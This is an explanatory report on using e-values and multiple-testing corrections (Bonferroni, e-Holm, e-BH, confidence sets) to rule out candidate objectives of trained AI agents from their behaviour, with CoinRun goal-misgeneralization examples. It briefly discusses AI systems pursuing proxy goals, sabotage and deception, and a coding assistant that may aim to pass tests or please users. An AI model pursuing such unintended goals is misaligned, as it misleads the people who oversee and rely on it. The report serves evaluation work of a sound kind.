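# Controlling false rejections when behaviour is used to rule out many candidate goals: multiple testing with e-values

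## Why ruling out many goals at once produces errors

Multiple testing is the branch of statistics that deals with the errors that build up as the number of tests grows. It matters for AI safety because developers train many AI systems by reward, and the reward does not determine which objective the trained system pursues. To find the objective, an evaluator can list candidates, watch the system act, and rule out those that fit its behaviour badly. Each time, the evaluator may mistakenly rule out an objective that the system does pursue. With dozens of candidates, some mistakes become likely unless the evaluator adjusts the standard of evidence to the length of the list.

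The statistical methods for controlling false rejections across many tests are well established. This report mostly derives their application to goals from the methods themselves, because published trials on AI models test how often a model behaves in some way rather than which objective it pursues.

### One behaviour, several goals

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple video game for measuring how well trained agents cope with unfamiliar levels. In the original version, the character starts at the far left, a single coin lies at the far right, and obstacles stand between them. The coin is the only source of reward, and an agent that learns by trial and error learns to reach it reliably. Its behaviour then fits the goals "get the coin", "run to the right" and "go to the wall at the end" equally well, because all three lead to the same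 behaviour in every training level.

To distinguish these goals, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and then put the coin at random reachable places. The agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result from a replication with the coin in the middle of the level. This result counts against "get the coin" but not against the other two goals, so Langosco and colleagues also built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached that wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

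Results are rarely as clean as 114 out of 114. An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it sometimes, so Langosco and colleagues measured how often an agent would touch an invisible coin by accident. Their agent missed the real coin less often than this baseline implied. To judge whether an agent has missed the coin too many times for the coin to be its goal, an evaluator needs to know how probable each outcome would be if it were.

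*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines when a level distinguishes a true goal from a proxy, meaning a different goal that mostly rewards the same behaviour. A level is non-distinguishing if every way of acting that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, and distinguishing otherwise. In the paper's example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that usually lies in one corner. Only the rare mazes where the cheese is elsewhere distinguish "go to the cheese" from "go to the corner".

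Even a toy setting can have many candidate goals. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to seek objects such as a red cross, then ran each agent for 100 episodes on each of 276 pairs of objects. Shape tended to drive the agents' choices more than colour, and what an agent learned to value in the first stage of training could persist after a second stage with a different target. The test objects came in four colours and six shapes, so counting each colour, each shape and each of the 24 combinations as a possible goal already gives 34 candidates.

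### Testing a single goal

A goal hypothesis is a statement that the system pursues a given objective, precise enough to give probabilities for its behaviour. An invented example for CoinRun is that the agent pursues the coin and, in each level where the coin has been moved, misses it with probability 10%, independently of other levels. In statistical terms, the goal hypothesis is the null hypothesis, the claim being tested. Rejecting it means ruling it out, and a false rejection means ruling it out when it is true.

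Each null hypothesis here is that the system has a particular objective, whereas in most textbook cases it is that a treatment has no effect. Rejecting the hypothesis therefore means concluding that the system lacks that objective. If the objective is harmful, a false rejection leaves the evaluator believing the system doesn't have it when it does.

A p-value is a number that, if the hypothesis is true, falls at or below any level u with probability at most u. The usual p-value is the probability, under the hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. Suppose the agent misses 5 coins in 20 levels. Under the invented hypothesis, the probability of 5 or more misses is about 4.3%, which is the p-value. The evaluator rejects the hypothesis if the p-value is at or below the significance level α, a cut-off fixed before seeing the data and commonly set at 5%. Since 4.3% is below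 5%, the evaluator rejects. By the definition of a p-value, this rule rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most α.

Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that a p-value tests every assumption behind it, and that a small one does not identify which assumption is wrong. This matters when testing goals, since an agent may miss the coin because it wants something else or because it fell on an obstacle. The invented hypothesis assumes both an objective and a level of skill, so rejecting it is evidence only that at least one of the two is wrong.

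### Testing forty goals

Suppose an evaluator tests 40 goal hypotheses at the 5% level, and all 40 are true. This requires hypotheses that can be true together, such as "k is among the system's objectives" for different goals k. If at most one candidate can be true, there can be at most one false rejection. Each test has a 5% chance of a false rejection, so the expected number is 40 × 0.05 = 2. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false rejections is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one is about 87%.

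The expected number of false rejections is two however the tests are related, but the 87% chance of at least one assumes that the tests are independent. If all 40 tests always agreed, there would be a 5% chance of 40 false rejections and a 95% chance of none. At the other extreme, every run of the battery could produce exactly two. When an evaluator scores the same episodes against all 40 goals, the tests will be related, and the evaluator will seldom know how.

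Statisticians mainly use two measures of error across a whole list of hypotheses. The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability of making at least one false rejection. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of false rejections among all rejections, with the share counted as zero when nothing is rejected. The name comes from earlier work by Sorić, who called a rejected hypothesis a "statistical discovery".

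A small case shows how far apart the two can lie. Of ten goal hypotheses, two are true and eight are false. The tests always reject the eight false ones, and they reject each true one with probability 5%, independently. Three outcomes are possible:

| False rejections | All rejections | Share that are false | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 90.25% |
| 1 | 9 | 1/9 | 9.50% |
| 2 | 10 | 1/5 | 0.25% |

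The FWER is the sum of the last two probabilities, 9.75%. The FDR is the probability-weighted average of the shares, about 1.1%. Benjamini and Hochberg show that the FDR never exceeds the FWER, and that the two are equal when every hypothesis is true, since any rejection is then false and the share is 1. For the same reason, no procedure that ever rejects anything can guarantee a low share every time. The FDR is an average over imagined repetitions, so the share of false rejections in a particular list of rejected goals may be much higher. The choice of which rate to limit depends on what the evaluator will use the list for.

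The simplest protection is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 40 goals, each test is run at the 0.125% level, which keeps the FWER at or below 5% however the tests depend on one another. The correction also makes false hypotheses harder to reject. In the CoinRun example, 5 misses in 20 levels were enough to reject at the 5% level, but the evaluator would need 8 at the 0.125% level.

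### The e-value as a gambler's wealth

An e-value is a non-negative number, computed from the data, whose expectation is at most one if the hypothesis is true. Large values are evidence against the hypothesis. The name dates from 2020, according to *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2025), but likelihood ratios, the oldest examples, have been used for about a century.

Glenn Shafer's *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019) explains the idea through gambling. The price of each bet is its expected payoff if the hypothesis is true. A sceptic chooses a payoff that is never negative, buys it at that price before seeing the outcome, and reports the factor by which the money grew. Suppose again that the hypothesis is that the agent misses a moved coin with probability 10%. The sceptic could pay $1 for a ticket that returns $5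 if the agent misses the coin in the next level and $5/9, about 56 cents, if it does not. The expected payoff is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 5/9 = 1, so the price is fair. If the agent misses, the sceptic can stake the whole $5 on the same bet again, and a second miss turns it into $25. The final wealth from a starting $1 is an e-value.

If the hypothesis is true, the sceptic has no way to make money on average, and great wealth must be rare. Markov's inequality says how rare. Write E for the e-value, and let I equal 1 when E is at least 1/α and 0 otherwise. Then I is never larger than αE: when E reaches 1/α, αE is at least 1, and when it does not, I is 0 while αE cannot be negative. Taking expectations under the hypothesis gives

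P(E ≥ 1/α) = expectation of I ≤ α × (expectation of E) ≤ α.

For α = 5%, an evaluator who rejects a hypothesis whenever its e-value reaches 20 will reject a true hypothesis with probability at most 5%.

The bound is often loose. After two levels in the example, the sceptic's wealth reaches 20 only if the agent misses both coins, which happens 1% of the time under the hypothesis. Ramdas and Wang compare p-values and e-values for a measurement that is normally distributed around zero under the hypothesis. A p-value of 0.01 needs a result 2.58 standard deviations from zero, while the e-value they plot reaches 100 only at about 3.27. In *False discovery rate control with e-values*, Wang and Ramdas (2021) accept that p-values will often lead to more rejections when the assumptions behind them hold. They favour e-values where data depend on one another in complicated ways, because an e-value requires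 a bound on one expectation rather than knowledge of a whole distribution. Evaluations that reuse the same episodes for many goals seem to be such a case.

Using e-values does not remove the multiplicity problem. An ordinary test at the 5% level is a bet that costs $1 and pays $20 if the result is significant and nothing otherwise. *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* describes a scientist who tries 20 factors and gets a significant result only on the last. She staked $1 on each try and won $20, so she only broke even. Similarly, testing 40 true goal hypotheses with an e-value threshold of 20 can still produce two false rejections on average. The Bonferroni correction for 40 hypotheses raises that threshold from 20 to 800.

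### Goals that survive

Some goals cannot be separated by any test the evaluator can run. Suppose two goal hypotheses give the same probabilities for behaviour in every available situation, and one of them is true. A valid 5% test of the false one will fail to reject it at least 95% of the time, however many episodes the evaluator collects, because behaviour follows the probabilities it predicts. Separating the goals in CoinRun took a new situation, the permeable wall, which someone had to think of. Some other pairs cannot be separated in any situation. For example, doubling every reward gives a formally different objective with the same best behaviour everywhere.

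Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove how far such ambiguity can extend to new situations. In one of their examples, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and has learned their effects exactly. Bellot et al. construct two internal models of the world that agree on everything an observer could record. When another drug holds the patient's blood pressure at a fixed value, the first model gives the treatments average benefits of 0.2 and 0.8, and the second gives 0.8 and 0.4. The AI's choice of treatment would therefore depend on which model it has, and an observer could not tell this from the old records.

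In that example, the AI's goal is fixed and only its beliefs are ambiguous. Bellot and colleagues then let the goal vary too. If the AI may have adopted a proxy whose relation to the observed reward is unknown, an observer can infer nothing from its past behaviour about its choices in new conditions. But an observer who can bound how closely the proxy tracks the reward, or who has seen the AI perform competently in several environments, can narrow the range of possible choices, sometimes enough to rule one out.

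When a test fails to reject a candidate goal, that is only weak evidence for the goal, even if the test could in principle have rejected it. Greenland and colleagues warn that a large p-value often means only that the data cannot distinguish among many competing hypotheses. Suppose a CoinRun agent actually misses a fifth of the moved coins, twice the rate that the invented hypothesis allows. The 20-level test at 5% significance would still fail to reject that hypothesis about 63% of the time. Even if every other candidate is rejected, the remaining goal may be wrong, because the system's actual objective may never have been on the list.

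## Choosing the hypotheses and the error to be limited

Before collecting any behaviour, an evaluator has to decide whether each hypothesis claims that the system's objective is exactly k or only that k is among its objectives. The two claims call for different thresholds and error rates.

### Exclusive and overlapping goals

Goal hypotheses are exclusive if at most one of them can be true. For the CoinRun agent, exclusive hypotheses might be that the objective is exactly to get the coin, exactly to run to the right, or exactly to reach the end wall. Overlapping hypotheses can be true together, such as the hypotheses that a hypothetical coding assistant's objectives include passing the tests, that they include pleasing the user, and that they include finishing quickly.

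An exclusive hypothesis is easier to turn into probabilities because it fixes everything the system wants. The hypothesis "the coin is among the objectives" covers both an agent that wants only the coin and one that also likes running to the right, and these agents behave differently. Statisticians call a hypothesis like this second one composite. A valid e-value for it must have an expectation of at most one under every pattern of behaviour it allows.

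In some lists, only some of the hypotheses exclude each other. For example, an evaluator may test ten goals at each of four checkpoints (versions of the model saved during training), which gives 40 hypotheses, such as "at checkpoint 3, the objective is exactly to get the coin". At most one hypothesis can be true at each checkpoint, so up to four can be true in total, for instance when a goal learned early persists to the end of training.

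An evaluator can also turn an overlapping list of objectives into an exclusive one by listing their combinations instead. Ten possible objectives have 1,023 non-empty combinations, and at most one of these can be the system's complete set of objectives. Each combination needs its own e-value, but the longer list does not require a higher threshold.

### The surviving goals as a confidence set

Suppose that the hypotheses are mutually exclusive, that the true goal is on the list, and that the evaluator rejects every goal whose e-value reaches 1/α. Rejecting any other goal is correct, so a false rejection occurs only if the true goal's e-value reaches 1/α. By Markov's inequality, this has probability at most α. The true goal therefore stays on the list with probability at least 1 − α, however many candidates there are and however their e-values depend on one another. At α = 5%, the threshold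 is 20 whether the list has 40 goals or 4,000. Raising it to 800, the Bonferroni value for 40 goals, would mainly leave more false goals on the list.

The surviving goals form a confidence set for the true goal. In *Confidence and discoveries with e-values*, Vovk and Wang (2019) similarly define an e-confidence region as all the hypotheses whose e-values stay below a chosen threshold. If the evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times, the set would contain the true goal in at least 95% of the repetitions. When the data are weak, it will also contain many other goals.

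*Bringing Closure to False Discovery Rate Control* (Xu, Solari and colleagues, 2026) gives the general reason why mutually exclusive hypotheses need no correction. A testing method only has to limit false rejections for sets of hypotheses that could be exactly the true ones. The paper's example has six hypotheses, each stating that two of four quantities are equal. If A equals B and B equals C, then A must equal C, so only 15 of the 64 subsets of these hypotheses can be exactly the true ones. With 40 mutually exclusive goals, only 41 subsets are possible, namely each goal alone and the empty set.

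The same reasoning applies to the list with four checkpoints, where at most four of the 40 hypotheses can be true. An evaluator who wants to keep all the true ones with probability at least 95% can use a threshold of 4/α = 80. Each true hypothesis then has at most an α/4 chance of being rejected, so the chance of rejecting any of them is at most α. If each checkpoint is a separate question, a threshold of 20 is enough.

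The evaluator can use a confidence set to answer other questions about the true goal. If seven goals survive and none is harmful, the evaluator can conclude with 95% confidence that the true goal is harmless, provided that it was on the list. Vovk and Wang point out that the same confidence covers any number of such conclusions at once, because they are all correct whenever the true hypothesis survives. They measure the data's support for such a conclusion by the smallest e-value among the hypotheses that contradict it. If the harmful goals have e-values of 35, 90 and 600, the support for "the true goal is harmless" is 35.

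If no goal survives, either the true goal was not on the list or an event with a probability of at most 5% occurred. An empty set is therefore a good reason to look for new candidates. An evaluator who doubts that any candidate is exactly right could instead look for the goals that predict behaviour best. Statisticians compare forecasting models in this way using a model confidence set, which contains the best models on a list with a given level of confidence. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) uses e-processes to extend this method to data that keep arriving, with a guarantee that holds at all times simultaneously. Applied to goals, the method would identify the best predictors of behaviour, which may not be the goals the system is pursuing.

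### Why a low false discovery rate is not enough for exclusive goals

If one of 40 mutually exclusive goals is true, an evaluator who rejects all 40 without looking at any data always makes exactly one false rejection. The false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected share of rejections that are false, is then 1/40, or 2.5%. This is below a limit of 5%, but the evaluator always rejects the true goal, so the family-wise error rate (FWER), the probability of at least one false rejection, is 100%.

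The FDR stays low because only one of the 40 rejections, that of the true goal, is false. At a limit of 5%, the same thing can happen with any exclusive list of 20 or more goals, and an evaluator can always lengthen a list by adding absurd goals such as standing still. Nobody would use this rule in practice, but it satisfies the FDR guarantee, so that guarantee alone does not prevent the true goal from being rejected. The e-BH procedure, the standard way to control the FDR with e-values, avoids this problem because it never rejects a goal whose e-value is below 1/α, but some stronger procedures can.

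Dilution also matters for overlapping goals when the evaluator cares about only some of them. Suppose an evaluator always rejects the same 20 goals, two of which are harmful, and the only false rejection is of a harmful goal. The FDR for the whole list is 5%, but half of the rejections among the harmful goals are wrong. Xu and colleagues describe the same difficulty in brain imaging, where researchers test many small points and then interpret the results region by region. An FDR limit for the whole brain is not very informative about any one region. An evaluator who worries mainly about a few harmful goals would do better to test them as a separate list with its own error limit.

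### Overlapping goals when no error is tolerable

When any number of the 40 hypotheses may be true, the Bonferroni correction requires an e-value of at least K/α = 800 for each rejection. An evaluator can often lower this threshold without weakening the guarantee by using the list of which hypotheses can be true together.

For each set S of hypotheses, the evaluator tests the claim that the true hypotheses are exactly those in S. If the claim is correct, every e-value in S has an expectation of at most one, and so does their average, however the e-values are related. The average is therefore an e-value for the combination S, and the evaluator rejects S when the average reaches 1/α. The evaluator rules out a single goal only after rejecting every combination that contains it. At most one combination can be the true one, and the evaluator rejects that combination with probability at most α.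 Unless it is rejected, none of the goals in it can be ruled out, so the family-wise error rate (FWER) is at most α. Statisticians call this method closed testing, and the version with plain averages is the e-Holm procedure.

Forty goals have more than a trillion combinations, but nobody has to go through them. Hartog and Lei (2025), in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values*, prove that the e-Holm procedure amounts to a single threshold. The evaluator rejects a goal if its e-value is at least

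1/α + the sum of (1/α − eⱼ) over all goals j whose e-value eⱼ is below 1/α.

The formula works because the hardest combination to reject is the goal together with every goal whose e-value is below 1/α. Suppose 30 of the 40 goals have e-values of 20 or more, and the other ten have e-values of 0.5. Each of the ten falls short of 20 by 19.5, so the threshold is 20 + 195 = 215. In the worst case, where one goal has a large e-value and the other 39 have e-values of zero, the threshold is again 800.

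The gain can be modest. Hartog and Lei simulated 20 hypotheses, five of them false, and collected data until the first rejection. E-Holm rejected sooner than the corresponding p-value procedure in at least 5% of runs and later in none. When the two differed, e-Holm typically needed about a tenth fewer observations, or better.

Controlling the FWER makes sense when a single wrong exclusion could do serious harm, even if all the others are correct. Hartog and Lei give the example of clinical trials that compare several doses or outcomes, where one false positive can lead doctors to adopt a treatment that doesn't work. Similarly, an AI developer might stop monitoring a model for sabotage because an evaluator wrongly ruled out sabotage as one of the model's objectives.

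### Overlapping goals when some errors are acceptable

The FDR suits a list that guides further work. If rejecting a goal only means that it gets fewer tests in the next round, a mistake wastes some time and later evidence may correct it. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind choose the FDR for a related task, searching for patterns in a model's behaviour. One of their example null hypotheses is that a model asked to summarise a famous novel writes more than 100 words at most 20% of the time. Rejecting it means reporting that the model exceeds 100 words more than 20% of the time. They argue that the FDR fits this task because limiting it guarantees that a high percentage of the reported patterns can be expected to be real.

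The argument applies only partly to goals. In its original setting, a false rejection adds a nonexistent pattern to a report, and later checks can expose the error. A wrongly rejected goal is no longer considered, so the mistake may be much harder to notice.

An evaluator may also want a statement about the particular goals rejected this time, which an FDR limit does not give. Vovk and Wang show how to bound the number of false rejections in any set of goals. Suppose six overlapping goals have e-values of 40, 40, 40, 40, 1 and 1, and α is 5%. The Bonferroni threshold is 120 and the e-Holm threshold is 58 (20 + 19 + 19), so neither method rejects any goal, but e-BH rejects the first four.

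The evaluator can say with 95% confidence that at most one of those four rejections is false, but not which, if any. If exactly two were false, the true hypotheses would include two with e-values of 40 and possibly the two with e-values of 1. The lowest average for such a combination is (40 + 40 + 1 + 1)/4 = 20.5. This reaches the threshold of 20, so the evaluator can reject every combination with exactly two false rejections. The lowest averages for three and four false rejections are 24.4 and 27, so the evaluator can reject those combinations too. With one false rejection, the average can be as low as (40 + 1 + 1)/3 = 14, which is below the threshold.

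In a larger example, Vovk and Wang simulated 200 hypotheses, half of them false, and rejected the 50 with the largest e-values. Using a threshold of 10, they could conclude with 90% confidence that at least 40 of the 50 rejections were correct. With a threshold of 100, which corresponds to 99% confidence, they could conclude only that at least 11 were correct. These bounds hold however the e-values depend on one another. For a given threshold, they also hold for all sets of hypotheses at once so, unlike with an ordinary FDR guarantee, an evaluator can look at the results before choosing a set to examine, such as the goals that involve deception.

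Evaluators can sometimes choose between controlling the FWER and the FDR after seeing the e-values. Xu and colleagues prove that procedures built from the same set of averages allow this. They suggest, for example, controlling the FWER when there are few rejections and the FDR when there are many. A small share of errors means little in a short list, because with only one rejection the share is either zero or 100%.

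### Goals suggested by the behaviour itself

Evaluators often think of a candidate goal only after watching the system. This is a sensible way to find goals, but evaluators normally cannot test a goal on the same behaviour that suggested it.

One danger is that the evaluator chooses which goal to test because the behaviour fits it badly. Suppose a system pursues all 40 goals on a list, and the test for each goal gives an e-value of 20 with probability 5% and zero otherwise. The evaluator finds the goal that the system seems to neglect most in the recordings, then tests only that goal on the same recordings. Although this is only one test, the evaluator has in effect selected the most extreme of 40 results. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one of the 40 e-values is 20 is again about 87%, and in that case the evaluator will have picked a goal with that e-value. The chosen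 e-value therefore has an expectation of about 17, when it should be at most one.

The opposite danger is that the evaluator writes the hypothesis to fit the data. After seeing an agent touch a red object in 15 of 20 episodes, an evaluator might propose that the agent pursues red objects and touches one with probability 75%. The same 20 episodes can hardly count against this hypothesis, even if it is false, because the evaluator took the figure from them.

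Testing on new behaviour solves both problems. The hypothesis is fixed before the new episodes are collected, so an e-value computed from those episodes alone has an expectation of at most one if the hypothesis is true, however the evaluator chose it. One procedure from Madras and colleagues separates proposing patterns from testing them in this way. It uses half of its query budget on a method that proposes patterns, then divides the other half equally among the proposals and tests each on new queries. Madras and colleagues note that a fixed model's output depends only on its prompt and not on earlier outputs. An agent that carries memories between episodes, however, would have to be reset before its new behaviour counted as fresh.

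Goals that were on the list from the start can keep their earlier evidence. Ramdas and Wang describe a follow-up study in which researchers select some hypotheses after a first round, collect more data on them, and multiply each old e-value by the new one. This is valid if the new e-value has an expectation of at most one given the earlier data. A goal with an e-value of 12 from the first test battery and 6 from the second ends with 72. A goal the evaluator thought of between the batteries has only the second e-value.

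Adding goals late also changes K, the number of hypotheses, and the thresholds for overlapping goals depend on K. A simple solution is to fix the maximum length of the list beforehand, for example 36 goals and four open places, and to give any unfilled place an e-value of zero.

If the goals are exclusive, the evaluator can sometimes test a goal thought of after seeing the behaviour without collecting new data. To do so, the evaluator must have fixed, before seeing any behaviour, a formula that gives a valid e-value for every goal that might later come to mind. The true goal's e-value then does not depend on when the evaluator thinks of it, so a threshold of 1/α still keeps the chance of rejecting it to at most α.

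### Choosing an error rate

The table gives the thresholds for 40 hypotheses at α = 5%.

| Hypotheses | Purpose | Error to limit | E-value needed to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Find the system's one objective | Losing the true goal | 20 |
| Exclusive within each of four checkpoints | Keep the true goals of all four | FWER | 80 |
| Overlapping | Rule out goals when one mistake could do serious harm | FWER | 800, or the lower e-Holm threshold |
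| Overlapping | Decide which goals to test further | FDR | Set by the e-BH procedure |
| Overlapping | Judge a set of goals chosen after seeing the results | Number of false rejections | No fixed value; averages give the bound |

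## Turning behaviour into an e-value for each goal

To calculate an e-value for a goal, an evaluator needs the probabilities of the system's behaviour if it pursues that goal, and the probabilities under a rival prediction. For each episode, the evaluator divides the rival probability of the observed behaviour by its probability under the goal. The e-value is the product of these ratios over all the episodes. Statisticians understand such ratios well, but the probabilities under the goal are less secure because they depend on assumptions about how a system with that goal would act.

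### From a goal to probabilities

The goal "get the coin" does not determine how often an agent that pursues it will miss. That takes a behaviour model, a rule that turns a goal into a probability for each action. A common choice is the softmax rule, which Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use to infer a person's goals from demonstrations:

P(a | s, g) = exp(β Q_g(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q_g(s, b)).

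The left side is the probability that a system with goal g takes action a in situation s. Q_g(s, a) is the total reward, measured by goal g, that the system can expect if it takes action a and then acts optimally for g. The sum in the denominator runs over every available action b and makes the probabilities add up to one. β measures how reliably the system picks better actions. At β = 0 it acts at random, and when β is large it almost always takes the best action. Suppose an agent can either take the coin or run past it, and taking it gives 1 more in expected total reward. With β = 2.2, the agent takes the coin with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2.2)), or about 90%.

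The value of β is only meaningful relative to the scale of the rewards. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a mouse that gains 1 if it reaches the cheese and loses 1 if it does not. With β = 1, the softmax mouse heads for the cheese 88% of the time. Doubling both rewards at the same β raises this to 98%, although the goal is unchanged. A goal hypothesis therefore has to specify both β and the reward scale.

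MacDermott and colleagues avoid the problem by using whichever β predicts the behaviour best. An evaluator who does not know β can similarly divide the rival's probability by the highest probability that any allowed β gives to the observed behaviour. The result is never larger than the ratio for the true β, so it is still an e-value. Ramdas and Wang call the general method universal inference. The evaluator should set a minimum for β, because if β may be zero, random behaviour is compatible with every goal, and only a system that steadily avoids the goal will give strong evidence against it.

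Nobody can calculate Q_g for a coding assistant, because it has too many possible actions to list. An evaluator can instead state a rate of behaviour directly, as Madras and colleagues do in their null hypotheses. For example, the goal hypothesis might be that the system favours k in at least 70% of paired choices. The evaluator must then argue separately that a system with k among its objectives would favour k that often.

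### Why the ratio is an e-value

Let p(x) be the probability of behaviour x in one episode if the goal hypothesis is true, and q(x) its probability under the rival. The episode contributes the factor q(x)/p(x), which statisticians call a likelihood ratio. If the goal hypothesis is true, the expectation of this factor is

Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1,

where the sum runs over all possible behaviours. If the rival allows some behaviour that is impossible under the goal, the sum leaves that behaviour out and comes to less than one, which is still valid.

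*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) also shows the converse, that every bet with an expectation of exactly one is a likelihood ratio for some rival. The gambler's ticket described earlier paid $5 for a missed coin and $5/9 otherwise. These payoffs are the likelihood ratios for a rival that misses half the coins, since 0.5/0.1 = 5 and 0.5/0.9 = 5/9.

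For several episodes, the evaluator multiplies the factors. Let Eₙ be the product after n episodes, with E₀ = 1. Given the first n − 1 episodes, Eₙ₋₁ is known and the next factor has an expectation of one, so the conditional expectation of Eₙ is Eₙ₋₁. Averaging over the earlier episodes shows that Eₙ and Eₙ₋₁ have the same overall expectation. The same argument applies at each step back to E₀, so the expectation of Eₙ is one.

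The proof assumes that p is the correct probability given everything that has happened so far, and that the evaluator fixes q before each episode begins. The episodes do not have to be independent. The evaluator does not have to model chance events in the environment, such as where an obstacle appears, because they have the same probability under the goal and the rival and therefore cancel.

### An exclusive goal: the coin

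Suppose the goal hypothesis is that the CoinRun agent's objective is to get the coin, and that it takes a moved coin with probability 0.9. Under the rival hypothesis, the agent just runs to the right and touches the coin by accident with probability 0.3. (An evaluator could estimate this probability with invisible coins, as Langosco and colleagues did.) The e-value is multiplied by 0.7/0.1 = 7 if the agent misses the coin and by 0.3/0.9 = 1/3 if it takes it. Under the goal hypothesis, the expected factor is 0.1 × 7 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 1, as required.

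If the agent ignores three coins and takes one, in any order, the e-value is 7 × 7 × 7 × 1/3, or about 114. Since the hypotheses are exclusive, the threshold is 20 and the evaluator rejects the coin goal. If the agent ignored another coin in a fifth level, the e-value would rise to just over 800, the Bonferroni threshold for 40 overlapping goals.

### An overlapping goal: paired choices

Suppose the evaluator repeatedly offers the system a choice between an option that serves k and one that does not. The goal hypothesis is that the system chooses the option that serves k at least 70% of the time, and the rival hypothesis is that it does so 40% of the time. Each choice for k multiplies the e-value by 0.4/0.7 = 4/7, and each choice against k multiplies it by 0.6/0.3 = 2. If the system chooses k in 6 of 20 choices, the e-value is (4/7)⁶ × 2¹⁴, or about 570. This is below 800, the Bonferroni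 threshold for 40 goals, so the evaluator could not reject k with that correction but might be able to with e-Holm.

The hypothesis covers every rate from 70% to 100%, while the calculation uses only 70%. This is enough. If the true rate is r, the expected factor for one choice is

r × 4/7 + (1 − r) × 2 = 2 − (10/7)r.

This equals 1 at r = 0.7 and falls as r rises, to 0.86 at r = 0.8 and 0.57 at r = 1. The e-value is therefore valid for every rate the hypothesis allows. Ramdas and Wang prove the same result for any family of distributions in which larger observations always favour the larger parameter.

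The rate can also differ between pairs. If the choices are independent and the rates across a fixed set of pairs average at least 70%, the expected factors average at most one. Positive numbers with an average of at most one have a product of at most one, so the e-value for the complete set is valid. It may not be valid partway through, since the pairs with the lowest rates might come first.

Rejecting this hypothesis means the system does not favour k in 70% of such choices. It could still give k some weight and choose it 50% of the time because other objectives usually matter more. An evaluator who wants to rule out weaker versions of the goal has to lower the 70%, which brings the hypothesis closer to the rival and makes it harder to reject.

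### How quickly the evidence grows

Because an e-value grows by multiplication, its logarithm grows by addition, and the average growth per episode is a good guide to how much behaviour an evaluator needs. If the rival in the coin case is right, the expected growth in the natural logarithm is

0.7 × ln 7 + 0.3 × ln(1/3) ≈ 1.03.

This multiplies the e-value by about 2.8 in a typical episode. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so reaching 20 takes roughly 3 episodes. The logarithm of 800 is about 6.7, so reaching 800 takes 6 to 7 episodes. If the coin goal is true instead, the expected growth is −0.79, and the e-value falls by more than half in a typical episode.

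These figures are averages, so an evaluator who fixes the number of episodes in advance should plan for more episodes. After exactly three episodes, the e-value reaches 20 only if the agent ignored all three coins, which has probability 34% under the rival. With eight episodes, the probability of reaching 20 is about 94%, and with fifteen, the probability of reaching 800 is about 95%.

Evidence accumulates much more slowly in the paired choices because the rates, 70% and 40%, are closer together. If the true rate is 40%, the natural log of the e-value grows by about 0.19 per choice on average, so it takes about 16 choices to reach an e-value of 20 and about 35 to reach 800. The evaluator was lucky to see 6 in 20. The expected 8 in 20 would have given an e-value of only 47.

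When the rival is right, the expected growth equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. This divergence is close to zero in ordinary CoinRun levels, where the coin goal and the rival predict almost the same behaviour, so a few levels that distinguish the goals provide more evidence than thousands of ordinary ones.

An evaluator could instead maximise the probability that the e-value reaches a given threshold. Ramdas and Wang point out that this gives the same all-or-nothing bet as an ordinary test. If that bet loses, the e-value is zero, and multiplying it by later evidence leaves it at zero. Maximising expected log growth avoids zeros and suits evidence that arrives in stages.

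### Choosing the rival

Any rival gives a valid e-value, but with a poorly chosen rival the test may never reject a false goal. Ramdas and Wang prove that using the system's actual behaviour probabilities as the rival gives the e-value its highest expected log growth. An evaluator seldom knows these probabilities, and a bad guess can greatly reduce that growth.

In the coin case, the e-value tends to grow only if the agent ignores more than about 36% of the coins. Below that rate it tends towards zero, even though any rate other than 10% makes the goal hypothesis false. The earlier example of 5 misses in 20 levels had a p-value of 4.3%, but its e-value with the 70% rival is about 0.001, because a miss rate of 25% is much closer to the goal's 10% than to the rival's 70%. Even a rival of exactly 25%, the best choice in hindsight, would have given an e-value of only 6.3.

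An evaluator who has several rivals in mind can use the mixture method, which splits the stake among them, by calculating a separate product for each rival and averaging the products at the end. With n equally weighted rivals, the average is at least 1/n of the largest product, however many episodes there are. With 39 other goals, the average is therefore at most 39 times smaller than the largest product, a loss that three or four more episodes would make up at the growth rate of the coin case.

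If the list is exclusive, the evaluator can compare every goal with the same alternative, a mixture of all the goals, including the one under test. Each goal's e-value is then its weight in the mixture divided by its posterior probability, which is the probability a Bayesian who started from those weights would now give it. A threshold of 20 rejects the goals whose probability has fallen to a twentieth of its starting value or less. Brown and colleagues calculate posteriors over reward functions in this way, using the softmax rule and equal starting weights. The error guarantee holds even if nobody believes the weights, which Ramdas and colleagues describe simply as shares of the gambler's money.

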